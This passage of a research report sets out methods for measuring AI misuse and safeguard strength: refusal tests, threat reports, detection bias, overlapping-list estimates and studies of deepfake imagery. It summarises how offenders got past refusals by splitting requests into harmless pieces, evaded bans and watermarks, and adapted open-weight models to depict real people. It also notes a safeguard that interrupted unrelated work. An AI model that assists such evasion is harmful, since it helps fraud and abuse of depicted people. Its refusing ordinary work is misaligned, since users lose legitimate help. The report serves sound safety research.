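### Separating safety training from filters and bans

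A study of misuse through a service should measure all of the service's safeguards together, because users face them together. Attributing the result to safety training is harder. In the earlier example of a model with an output filter, the bare model would score 90% and the service 98%, but safety training adds only 18 points beyond what the filter does alone. The developer can measure that difference by testing the service with and without each layer, but outsiders usually can't.

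For open-weight models, researchers can run the weights without any filter and measure the safety training directly. For closed models, they can compare different ways of reaching the same model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its public website. Through the API, the connection that programmers use, the same version gave a rating of 25 every time. GPT-5.1 Chat refused only through the API, in 6 of 20 runs on one date and 3 of 20 on another. The results show that neither the website nor the API is always stricter, although the request was not a case of serious misuse.

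Standing instructions, which a company gives the model before the user's first message, may explain some of these differences. Weidener and colleagues tried several versions on five models. Refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that the software around a model also matters, since the same model refused at different rates in different programs for scientific work.

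The API may have filters too. Anthropic's four models refused all the clearly harmful requests in *RefusalBench*, but every refusal came back as a notice from a content filter. The perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the models' safety training would have stopped the same requests. Zhang and colleagues found that the opposite error is also possible, because refusals credited to a filter may come from the model.

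Testers should therefore record the form of each refusal as well as whether the request was refused. A written explanation suggests that the model refused, and an error notice suggests that a filter blocked the request. Some cases will remain unclear. When Bugaud repeated the study on closed models through GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, 22 requests produced only empty replies after three tries. Bugaud counted them as refusals, which is right for measuring the service as a whole but doesn't show whether the model or a filter was responsible.

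Bans are even harder to measure because a tester who sends one request from a new account will rarely be banned. GAO's investigators used the platforms long enough to trigger account-level measures, but their results combine denials, removed information and suspended accounts in a single yes-or-no entry. A test designed to distinguish these measures would keep accounts open for weeks and record each one separately.

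### Dating the scores

Safeguards change so quickly that a score without a date is of little use. GAO ran its tests in the spring and released the results on 18 November 2026. By then, all four companies had told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests. Companies responded similarly to the chatbot tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. According to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, and Google and OpenAI said they had already introduced newer models.

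Newer versions of a model aren't always stricter. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than earlier versions at distinguishing risky requests from harmless ones, and no better at catching the risky ones.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), however, found that refusals varied less within a family of models than between families, even across several generations. It included the open-weight Llama and Qwen families, whose weights don't change after release. An old score for one of those models still applies to the original download, whereas a company can change a closed service without changing the model's name.

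For closed services, researchers can rerun a small fixed set of requests every month through the same access route, keeping the requests private so that developers can't train on them. If they also record the exact model version and settings, they can match each month's misuse with that month's safeguards.

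## Counting misuse

Once researchers have measured how strong each model's safeguards are, they need to know how much people misused it. Nobody has a complete count. Records that identify the model mostly come from its developer, and they depend on how hard the developer looked for misuse. Police forces, hotlines and academics keep records that depend less on the developer, but those rarely show which model an offender used.

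### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports, which describe people the companies have caught misusing their models. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That figure doesn't show how many networks OpenAI missed, or how many it would have found with twice the staff.

The companies also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the "most notable and novel threat activity" the company has found, and warns that they aren't typical. The number of cases in a report may mostly reflect editorial plans. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, contains seven, including two scams. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates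 in the US* (2026), from June, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, contain two each, all of them influence operations. OpenAI is more likely to have switched to shorter reports on a single theme than to have seen misuse of ChatGPT fall by 71% and scams stop.

Models that run on users' own computers produce no such reports, so nearly all the misuse in a count of published cases would be on closed services. One Chinese influence operation used locally run models, and OpenAI learned this only because someone involved also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about the work.

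Threat reports are much better evidence of how misuse happens. The October 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked for individually harmless pieces of code, which OpenAI thinks they probably assembled elsewhere. A study that judged each request separately could miss this case, which is a good reason to count people or operations instead.

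The reports give weaker evidence of how much harm followed. OpenAI estimated that a romance scam run from Cambodia was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, which it could not verify. It also considered its evidence too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

Counts of banned accounts cover far more people. Anthropic publishes them in its Transparency Hub, which reports 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (February 2025 edition), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition), and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition). Bans fell by 37% and then more than doubled, but the cause can't be determined from the figures. The number of users may have changed, or people may have registered fake accounts in bulk. Anthropic may also have counted more kinds of violation, since the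 latest edition lists breaches of its regional restrictions among the grounds for action and the earlier ones don't mention them. Someone who uses Claude from an unsupported country may be doing nothing harmful.

### What other people record

Crime forums let researchers observe offenders without a developer's help. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion site on the dark web, and searched them for 32 AI-related terms. Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3%, contained one. One hacking community accounted for 62% of these, while the communities devoted to exploiting banks and laundering money produced eight between them. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether fraudsters rarely use AI for those tasks or use it without discussing it where outsiders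 can read it.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looked specifically for uncensored models and narrowed 16,106 listings on three crime forums to 32 relevant ones. Twenty promoted applications built on uncensored models, and in the other 12 users shared instructions for building one. These listings are evidence that a supply exists, but they don't show how many people use it.

Forum posts can fall even as use rises. Hughes and colleagues found that threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined. They suggest that people may have stopped asking because the methods had started to work. They also caution that the most successful users of AI have little reason to share what they know.

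Hughes and colleagues also suggest tracking the price of AI-made nude images of real people, which should rise if safeguards make the images harder to produce. In 2023, a forum user was selling them at $1 each, or $75 for 90. This measure is promising because it doesn't require anyone to count posts or detect each case, though cheaper computing or more competition between sellers would also affect the price.

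Forums and threat reports give very different impressions of AI-assisted hacking. Hughes and colleagues extended their forum data to July 2026, reaching 175,290 threads, and still found that people mostly used AI for ordinary programming and that beginners struggled to get anything useful from it. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals and suspected state hackers who had AI agents carry out large parts of their attacks. Both accounts could be accurate. Forums overrepresent talkative, low-level offenders, and threat reports overrepresent the most striking cases, so neither shows what a typical offender does.

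Child-protection hotlines receive reports from the public and from companies, so their totals depend partly on how well companies detect abuse material, as ban counts do. The reports can also concern material that no model made. Anthropic's figures, for example, cover material that users uploaded to its services.

Fraud complaints come from victims, who have no connection to the developer. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the FBI's complaint centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, of which 22,364 (2.2%) referred to AI. Those complaints accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports a higher share for investment scams, at $632 million (about 7%) of $8.6 billion.

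These figures depend on what victims noticed. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the FBI counted complaints that "contained references to" AI, but a victim of a convincing fake voice may never realise that it was fake. The FBI thinks the figures could be too low. It first published them for 2025, so there is no trend yet, and any rise next year could partly reflect greater awareness. Victims can also rarely tell which model a scammer used.

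Incident databases rely heavily on news coverage, so they over-represent events that are new, shocking or connected with a famous product. Once a type of scam becomes routine, journalists may lose interest, and the count can fall even as the scam becomes more common. Court records can provide firmer evidence about individual cases, because prosecutors sometimes recover an offender's conversations with a model. But these records cover only people who were charged, often long after the offence.

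### Detection bias

All these sources share a problem that a short formula describes:

observed misuse = true misuse × chance of detection

Suppose service A has 1,000 cases of misuse and finds 40% of them, while service B has 3,000 and finds 5%. A reports 400 cases and B reports 150. A appears to have 2.7 times as much misuse as B, when it really has a third as much.

Differences in how readily misuse is detected can bias a study of safety training. A developer that trains its models strictly probably also monitors its users closely, and refusals alert its investigators. Both inflate the observed misuse of strict models and make safety training look less effective than it is. People who expect a refusal may also disguise their requests and become harder to catch, which biases the estimate somewhat in the other direction.

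Detection can also change over time on a single service. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first half, it described using hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file with a list of known abuse images. For the second, it described also using classifiers, which can recognise images that aren't on any list. The eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or both, and the published totals aren't enough to separate the two.

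A similar doubt applies to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The share of accounts the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026. They attribute this mainly to changes in what attackers do, but accept that better detection may have contributed. They also selected only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques, so the sample probably over-represents heavy users of Claude.

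If two services detect about the same share of misuse, the bias largely cancels out in the ratio of their counts, even if researchers don't know what that share is. When the shares may differ, researchers can report how large the difference would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, A has more misuse than B only if misuse on A is less than 2.7 times as likely to be detected as misuse on B. A reader who knows that A employs far more investigators can judge whether that is plausible.

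Measuring detection directly would be better. An auditor could open 100 accounts on each service, use them as an offender would, and record how many each service catches. If A caught 40 and B caught 5, dividing the reported cases by those rates would recover the true totals of 1,000 and 3,000. The estimate for B would be imprecise, because with only 5 of 100 accounts caught, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 1,300 to 9,100. Testers would also have to behave like real offenders, which is hard to do legally.

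### Estimating from overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could, in principle, estimate how many malicious actors have never been caught.

Suppose one developer has a list of 200 actors, another has a list of 150, and 30 appear on both. The first developer has found 30 of the second's 150, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all actors, the total is 200 / 0.2 = 1,000. In general:

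estimated total = (size of first list × size of second list) / number on both

The two lists contain 320 different actors, so the estimate implies that both developers missed about 680. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total has a margin of error of nearly 300 either way because of random variation.

The main assumption is independence, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an actor more or less likely to be on the other. The actor that both OpenAI and Anthropic caught shows why this is doubtful. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". After Anthropic exposed an operation in 2025, OpenAI linked the two to the same actor and said Anthropic's report had made the connection possible.

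Developers also share information before they publish anything. Anthropic passes intelligence to industry partners, and its *Threat Intelligence* lists such partners and public sources among the origins of its own leads. Sharing inflates the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimated total too low. Suppose 15 of the 30 names on both lists were on the second only because the first developer had passed them on. The second developer then found 135 actors by itself, 15 of them already on the first list, and the estimate would be 200 × 135 / 15 = 1,800, not 1,000.

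Differences between actors cause the same error even if the developers never communicate. If 200 careless actors and 1,800 careful ones all use both services, and each developer independently catches 60% of the careless and 5% of the careful, the developers end up with a list of 210 names each and about 77 names in common. The formula then gives an estimate of fewer than 600 actors instead of 2,000, because the overlap consists almost entirely of careless actors.

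Other problems make the estimate too high. Each developer uses its own code names for actors, so developers may not realise that two entries are the same group, as could easily have happened with A2Z. If 40 actors in the first example were on both lists but the developers recognised only 30 of them, they would estimate 1,000 actors instead of 750. Actors who use only one of the services also raise the estimate, because they can't appear on both lists.

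These errors might partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some kinds of dependence between them. The published reports contain far too few names for this, and developers did not select those names at random. Developers would have to let a trusted third party match their full lists, including the actors they have chosen not to publicise, and record where each lead came from.

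### Correcting for classifier errors

Nobody can read millions of conversations or posts, so researchers use classifiers, usually language models, to flag those that look like misuse. Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of real misuse that it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent material that it correctly leaves alone. If researchers know both, they can correct the share it flags:

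true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of conversations. The true share of conversations that involve misuse is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. In 10,000 conversations, there would be about 230 cases of misuse, of which the classifier would flag 207. It would also flag 3% of the 9,770 innocent conversations, or about 293, so more than half of its 500 flags would be wrong.

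Uncorrected counts can greatly understate a change in misuse because they include false alarms, which stay almost constant. If the flagged share fell from 5% to 4% after a developer tightened its safeguards, misuse would appear to fall by a fifth, but the corrected share would fall by about half, from 2.3% to 1.1%.

The correction depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. With 5% flagged, a specificity of 0.98 would imply a true share of 3.4%, and one of 0.96 would imply 1.2%. Specificity can easily differ this much between services. For example, a model popular with security professionals will receive many innocent requests that look like hacking. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out, so a classifier that flagged every conversation containing a scam message could flag mostly potential victims.

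Researchers should check random samples of both flagged and unflagged material by hand, separately for each service and period. Checking only the flagged material is easier but doesn't measure sensitivity, the share of relevant material that gets flagged. Hughes and colleagues had a language model sort 97,895 forum threads, and it marked 2,603 as related to "vibe coding", or programming by describing to an AI model what the code should do. The researchers judged about 80% of those relevant, or roughly 2,080 threads. But if 2% of the other 95,292 threads were also relevant, the model would have missed about 1,900.

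The same classifier did much worse on finer distinctions. Hughes and colleagues also used it to identify threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier or had changed how they worked, which is the kind of information a study of uplift most needs. These labels were wrong so often that the researchers dropped them from the quantitative analysis.

### Choosing a denominator

A total count is enough to answer how much misuse happened, but a comparison of two services usually needs a rate, because one may be much larger. The choice of denominator can decide which service looks worse. The figures in this table are invented:

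| | Service C | Service D |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 1 million |
| Requests | 1 billion | 400 million |
| People misusing the service | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| People misusing it per 10,000 users | 5 | 10 |
| Harmful requests per million requests | 50 | 12.5 |

Service D has twice the rate of misuse per user, but a quarter of the rate per request because its users are much more active. The rate per user better indicates how likely a typical user is to misuse the service, while the rate per request is more useful for deciding how much traffic to inspect.

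Requests are an especially poor unit for studying safety training, because people send more of them when they are refused. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 90% of the time, people who try up to five times send an average of 4.1 harmful requests each. They would each send one to a model that always answers. Counting harmful requests would make the stricter model look about four times worse, although it stops 59% of those people. Researchers should count the people who got what they wanted, or at least count harmful answers.

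Requests to AI agents are even harder to interpret, because one instruction from a user can set off a long series of actions. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the banned accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Users are also hard to count because companies observe accounts rather than people. The Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's report ran several accounts. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts, as well as requests for help evading bans. A strict service that bans the same person ten times may record ten offenders, while a lax one records one. Misuse can also appear under an innocent customer's name. In a case from Anthropic's 2026 report, an attacker used a stolen API key (a code that gives software access to a model) for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

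For sexual images, researchers can count the images, the people who made them or the people depicted. Images are the easiest to count, but the totals can mislead because one prompt may produce several pictures and one offender may make hundreds of the same victim. If a safeguard cuts the number of images per victim from 100 to 10 but doesn't reduce the number of victims, an image count would show a 90% improvement, even though many of those victims would not consider themselves 90% better off. Where possible, a study should also report the number of people depicted.

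### Linking content to a model

When researchers find harmful material online, they must work out which model made it, which is much easier for a developer with records of its model's output. OpenAI's June 2026 report described fake accounts on X that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. The accounts repeatedly promoted posts from a network that used ChatGPT, but none of their own text appeared to come from OpenAI's models. An outsider who linked the accounts to that network might have attributed all their posts to ChatGPT.

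Outsiders have to rely on clues such as watermarks, and offenders try to remove these. Hughes and colleagues found that requests for watermark removal increased on crime forums after January 2026. One scam network asked ChatGPT to remove its long dashes, which many people regard as a sign of AI writing. The material researchers can still identify will come disproportionately from careless users and models with durable watermarks. This is another form of detection bias, and it would make developers that watermark their output look worse than those that don't.

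Even random mistakes about which model made an image shrink the measured difference between models. Suppose one model made 800 harmful images and another made 200, and researchers attribute 20% of each model's images to the other. They would count 680 and 320, so the first model would appear to have made about twice as many as the second instead of four times as many. It's usually better to put doubtful images in an "unknown" category and show how the result would change if all of them came from one model or the other.

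Some operations use several models. OpenAI caught a Russian influence operation using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that when actors use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of what an actor does with any one of them, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*. A study should count such an operation once in the total and separately record every model that contributed. Adding up each developer's cases would count an operation that used three models three times.

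## Comparing models available at the same time

The simplest way to estimate how much safeguards reduce misuse is to use test scores to divide developers into strict and lax groups, then compare each group's misuse per user over the same few months. A new law or a burst of publicity during those months will usually affect both groups, so it is unlikely to explain a difference between them. But strict and lax models also differ in ways unrelated to safeguards, many of which affect misuse.

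### What else differs between strict and lax models

Capability may matter most, because offenders prefer a model that works well. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined 15,349 altered versions of two open-weight families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, on the sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face. It found that 29% of the Flux versions targeted identifiable people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions. The paper links Flux's popularity to better image quality and cheaper customisation. Users can run either family without an account or a filter, so capability and cost alone could produce a fourfold difference.

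Developers also tend to put their strongest safeguards on their most dangerous models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5 because of its advanced cyber and biological capabilities. This makes safeguards look less effective than they are when models are compared, because the models with the strongest safeguards also have the most potential for misuse.

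A desire for privacy has the opposite effect. People who want no record of their requests will choose a model that runs on their own computer, and such models usually have the weakest safeguards. Suppose 20% of a lax model's users chose it for secrecy, compared with 5% of a strict model's users, and people who want secrecy are ten times as likely as others to misuse any model. The lax model will then have 1.9 times as much misuse per user (2.8 / 1.45), even if safeguards make no difference.

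Offenders seem to value control over their tools. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied 282,154 posts from a 4chan community that makes non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII). Three-quarters of requests for resources were for tools that let people generate images independently. When someone shared a small add-on file that adapts a model to a new subject, 90% of the reactions were positive. Links to commercial "nudification" products drew negative reactions 30% of the time.

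A related difference is how easily users can alter a model, since they can adapt open-weight models to purposes the developers never intended. Hawkins and colleagues report that making an add-on to depict a particular person can take as few as 20 photographs and as little as 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. People who lack the skill can pay someone else to do it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, analysed 4,847 paid requests on Civitai and found that most of the market was for tools that steer models towards content they were not trained to generate. At least 323 requests were for depictions of real people. Closed services don't normally allow such add-ons, which limits misuse whether or not the model refuses requests.

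Price could bias the comparison either way. A free service attracts casual offenders, but it also attracts many harmless users, who lower misuse per user. Payment may also deter offenders because it helps a company identify them.

Differences between groups of users can change which model appears to have the most misuse. Medeiros and colleagues also examined 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, where users tended to be less technical. The altered model that 4chan users mentioned most often (1,049 times) came up only 18 times on Reddit. A study that sampled only one of these forums could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which models offenders prefer.

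Language raises a similar problem. Developers may train a model to refuse more reliably in some languages than in others, and researchers who search only English-language sites will miss much of the misuse of models popular elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite a 2023 survey in which South Korean singers and actresses made up 53% of the people depicted in sexual deepfakes.

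### How confounding can reverse the result

A confounder can do more than shrink an effect. In this invented example, safeguards halve misuse among weak models and among capable ones, yet strict developers have more misuse per user overall:

| | Lax developers | Strict developers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models: users | 9 million | 1 million |
| Weak models: cases per million users | 20 | 10 |
| Capable models: users | 1 million | 9 million |
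| Capable models: cases per million users | 100 | 50 |
| All models: total cases | 280 | 460 |
| All models: cases per million users | 28 | 46 |

The strict developers look worse because 90% of their users have capable models, which attract five times as much misuse as weak ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. To correct for this, researchers can calculate what each group's rate would be if half its users had weak models and half had capable ones. The rates are then 60 per million for the lax developers and 30 per million for the strict ones, which recovers the true effect.

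Researchers can also use matching, pairing each strict model with a lax one of similar capability, price, language and type of access. Both methods need some overlap between strict and lax models on these characteristics. If every capable closed model is strict and every lax model is open-weight, no suitable pairs exist, and any adjusted estimate depends on guesses about models that nobody has released.

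Both methods also need accurate measurements of the confounder. Suppose the capability test in the example misclassifies the models used by 10% of users. Among models labelled weak, strict developers would have 30 cases per million users and lax ones 21, because the strict developers' group would include a few capable models with many users. Averaged over the two categories, both strict and lax developers would have about 40 cases per million, and strict safety training that actually halves misuse would seem to reduce it by only 2%. No single test captures how useful a model is to an offender, so errors of this size are plausible.

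Researchers should also avoid matching on anything that safeguards themselves change. If over-refusal drives network defenders away from a strict service, the mix of users who remain is partly a result of its safeguards. Matching that service with a lax one with the same mix would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. It's safer to match on characteristics the safeguards could not have influenced, such as the kinds of customers each developer had before releasing the model.

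### The CISPA study of 4chan

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), from the German information security research centre CISPA, provides some of the best data on which models offenders use. Its dataset contains 80,366 posts made between 27 January and 8 March 2026 on 4chan's Adult Requests board, where people post photographs and ask others to make sexual images of the person shown. The posts include 49,874 images and videos.

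Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 items of NSII. A commercial detector, Hive AI, found 13,539 fully synthetic images. A detector the researchers trained themselves found 2,363 real photographs in which AI had removed the person's clothing. The remaining 8,203 items were videos. The researchers counted every video they could process, after checking 200 and finding that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content.

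They also used Hive AI to identify which model made each item. For a fully synthetic image, Hive AI returns a list of possible models with a confidence score for each, and they chose the top one. For a video, they ran the detector on five random frames and chose the model it returned for most of them. They did not try to attribute the altered photographs, because the detector often mistakes these for real ones.

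This method attributes 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. It attributes 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 7.3% to Hunyuan, the next most common.

The percentages are uncertain for two reasons. Cui and colleagues cite evidence of Hive AI's accuracy at telling AI images from real ones, not at identifying which model made an image. The percentages also leave out altered photographs, which make up 15% of the images, and this may understate the role of closed services such as Grok that can edit a photograph on request.

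A few prolific users could also strongly influence the shares. Sixty-one named users posted 21% of all the items, and one of them posted 780. If all 780 were Wan videos, that user would account for about 14% of Wan's total. The board also doesn't cover private groups or people who use a nudification app and never post the result.

Even so, open-weight models clearly dominate what people post on this board. Cui and colleagues describe the leading ones as "lacking safety guardrails", but closed and open-weight models also differ in privacy, price, ease of alteration and their other safeguards. Any of these differences could produce the same pattern, so the data can't show that safety training keeps closed models off the list.

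The availability of add-ons seems to matter. SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, made 36% of the images of celebrities but only 18% of the images of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to the many ready-made add-ons for particular celebrities. SDXL's own safeguards cannot explain it, because they are the same whoever the image depicts.

The study also has no suitable comparison group. A model's share of NSII means little without its share of harmless images, because a model that makes 42% of all images would also make about 42% of the NSII if people chose models for NSII the same way they do for other images. Stable Diffusion's developers are known to have used a removable filter, and Wan's are known to have filtered the training data, so comparing the two families would not test safety training.

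Closed models are not necessarily safe either. Medeiros and colleagues studied 4chan posts from June to November 2025, in which Grok accounted for 12.9% of references to models and Stable Diffusion for 11.7%. A mention is weaker evidence of misuse than an image, since people may mention a model to complain about it. But Grok's share suggests that a permissive closed model can attract offenders despite its lack of privacy.

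### Outcomes that safeguards should not affect

Researchers can look for hidden differences between services by measuring something that safeguards should not change. For example, chatbots rarely refuse to write a school essay, so a difference in cheating rates between strict and lax services would probably reflect who uses them.

Suppose a strict service has half as much serious misuse per user as a lax one, but also only 80% as much cheating. If whatever lowers cheating lowers serious misuse in the same proportion, the safeguards reduce serious misuse to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 of what it would otherwise be, a reduction of about 38% rather than 50%. This is a strong assumption, because students who cheat may have little in common with people planning fraud. The method is still useful as a warning, because a large gap in cheating means the services' users are not alike.

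Kamachee and colleagues studied ten open-weight video generators, comparing each model's share of sexual content with its share of other content. In a search of altered models on Civitai and an archive site, Wan accounted for 62% of the sexual results and 41% of the others, so it is about 1.5 times as prominent in sexual content as one would expect from its general popularity.

The same ratio for another model, LTX-Video, was 2.33 in that search but 0.17 for finished videos on Civitai and 0.04 on Reddit, so it could rank as the most misused model or one of the least, depending on the source. As in the Stable Diffusion searches, not all of this content is misuse.

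In the search of altered models, the ratio ranged from 0.05 for Mochi 1 to 2.33 for LTX-Video, yet none of the ten developers' technical reports mentioned training the model to suppress sexual content or to resist tampering. Unless some developers did this without reporting it, factors other than safety training can make the ratio differ more than forty-fold between models. A study would have to separate the effect of safety training from the effects of those other factors.

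### Were ChatGPT and Nano Banana safer than Grok?

In January 2026, users of the social network X were publicly asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British non-profit, compared Grok with ChatGPT and Google's image generator, Nano Banana, which have filters or bans on explicit content. According to CIR's *Grok’d*, these two rivals were "far less visibly abused", which suggests that even basic safeguards can be effective.

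The conclusion is plausible, but CIR's data are not enough to test it. CIR collected requests to Grok on X during one hour on 7 January and analysed 1,625 of them, 72% of which concerned images of women. It collected no requests to ChatGPT or Nano Banana. CIR had to search by keyword and describes its findings as indicative rather than exhaustive.

CIR could find only abusive requests that were visible to outsiders. On X, the request and the resulting image appear in public, often beneath the victim's own post, whereas a request to ChatGPT is private, and outsiders learn of it only if someone shares the image and its origin is clear. If ChatGPT had received as many abusive requests in that hour, and 1% of them had become public in this way, CIR would have found about 16.

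Grok's position on X may also have increased the misuse itself. Offenders could use it on the same page where they found the photograph, and they had an audience there for the result. Someone who wants to humiliate a woman in front of her followers has less reason to use a private chatbot, even one with weak safeguards. Removing Grok from X without changing its safeguards might therefore have prevented much of the abuse.

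CIR's data better support a narrower claim, that a simple input filter could have blocked many of the requests, at least until people changed their wording. More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording with no purpose beyond nudification or degradation. The data don't show what training Grok to refuse would have added.

A fairer comparison would search for all three products in the same place. Kamachee and colleagues partly did this in November 2025, when they searched Reddit for Grok's video generator and the open-weight ones. Grok's share of sexual content was 0.58 times its share of other content, compared with 1.39 times for Wan. Within weeks, people were misusing Grok's image editor on a huge scale. A comparison on a single date can miss a risk that depends on one new feature.

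### Two near-matched pairs

The best comparisons involve two models that are almost identical apart from their safeguards. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 come close. Stability AI released the first generation between August and October 2022 and version 2.0 that November. Users could download both versions for free, run them privately and modify them. The company filtered adult images out of the training data for 2.0, but apparently not for SDXL, which followed in July 2023.

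Kamachee and colleagues also counted altered versions on Civitai that were tagged for sexual content. They found 37,075 for the first generation but only 186 for the second, a drop of 99.5%. The count rose again to 19,015 for SDXL, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to a general loss of interest.

The non-sexual altered versions on Civitai provide a check on this result. Kamachee and colleagues report that the ratio of sexual to non-sexual versions was 0.49 for the first generation and 0.20 for the second. These ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual versions of the first generation and 930 of the second, a drop of nearly 99%, so people had largely stopped adapting the model for any purpose. If this drop reflects the decline in the model's general popularity, filtering reduced sexual use by only a further 59%.

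The true effect of filtering could lie anywhere between these figures. Some users said they abandoned version 2.0 because it could not make sexual images. If so, filtering also caused part of its general unpopularity, and 59% is too low. Others complained that it also handled celebrities and artists poorly, which suggests that filtering was not the only change that mattered. Version 1.5 remained available and still had more than 3 million downloads a month when Hawkins and colleagues were writing, so a drop in sexual use of version 2.0 may not mean that people made fewer sexual images. Comparing the two versions also measures the effect of data filtering rather than safety training.

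Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, look like an even closer match. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. When someone asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, it passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

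However, the two models had very different users. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, along with selected biology researchers, as TechSpot reported. Suppose Fable 5 has 50 cases of misuse per million users and would have 100 without its extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has 2 per million among its vetted users. The safeguards halve misuse in this example, but a direct comparison of the two models would suggest that they increase it 25-fold.

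Even with identical users, comparing this pair would measure the effect of the system that redirects requests, not of safety training, because two services that run the same underlying model should have the same training to refuse. The two also differ in capability in practice. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights, but that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its safeguards interrupted work unrelated to hacking. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. Some of the misuse that a study attributes to Fable might therefore come from that model.

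Anthropic could turn this pair into a useful experiment by gradually admitting approved applicants to Mythos in random order and comparing those admitted with those still waiting, who would have only Fable. The two groups would then differ only in their access. But people who pass Anthropic's checks probably misuse either model so rarely that Anthropic would learn little about ordinary users.

### Too few developers

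Comparisons between developers are also weak because there are so few developers to compare. In the reversal example, strict developers had 460 cases and lax ones had 280, a difference that points in the wrong direction. Yet a standard test that treats the 20 million users as independent would put the probability of such a large gap arising by chance at less than one in ten billion.

When safeguards vary by developer, the sample size is roughly the number of developers, not the number of users. All the users of one service face the same safeguards, but they also share the same price, publicity and monitoring, any of which could affect misuse. Data from another million users would make the estimate of that service's misuse more precise, but would add no evidence about what caused it. A second model from the same developer adds only a little evidence, because it will share many of these features.

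A permutation test avoids this mistake by treating each developer as one observation. Suppose a study covers eight developers, four of them strict, and every strict developer has less misuse per user than every lax one. If strictness made no difference, any four of the eight would have been equally likely to have the lowest rates. The number of ways to choose four developers from eight is

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

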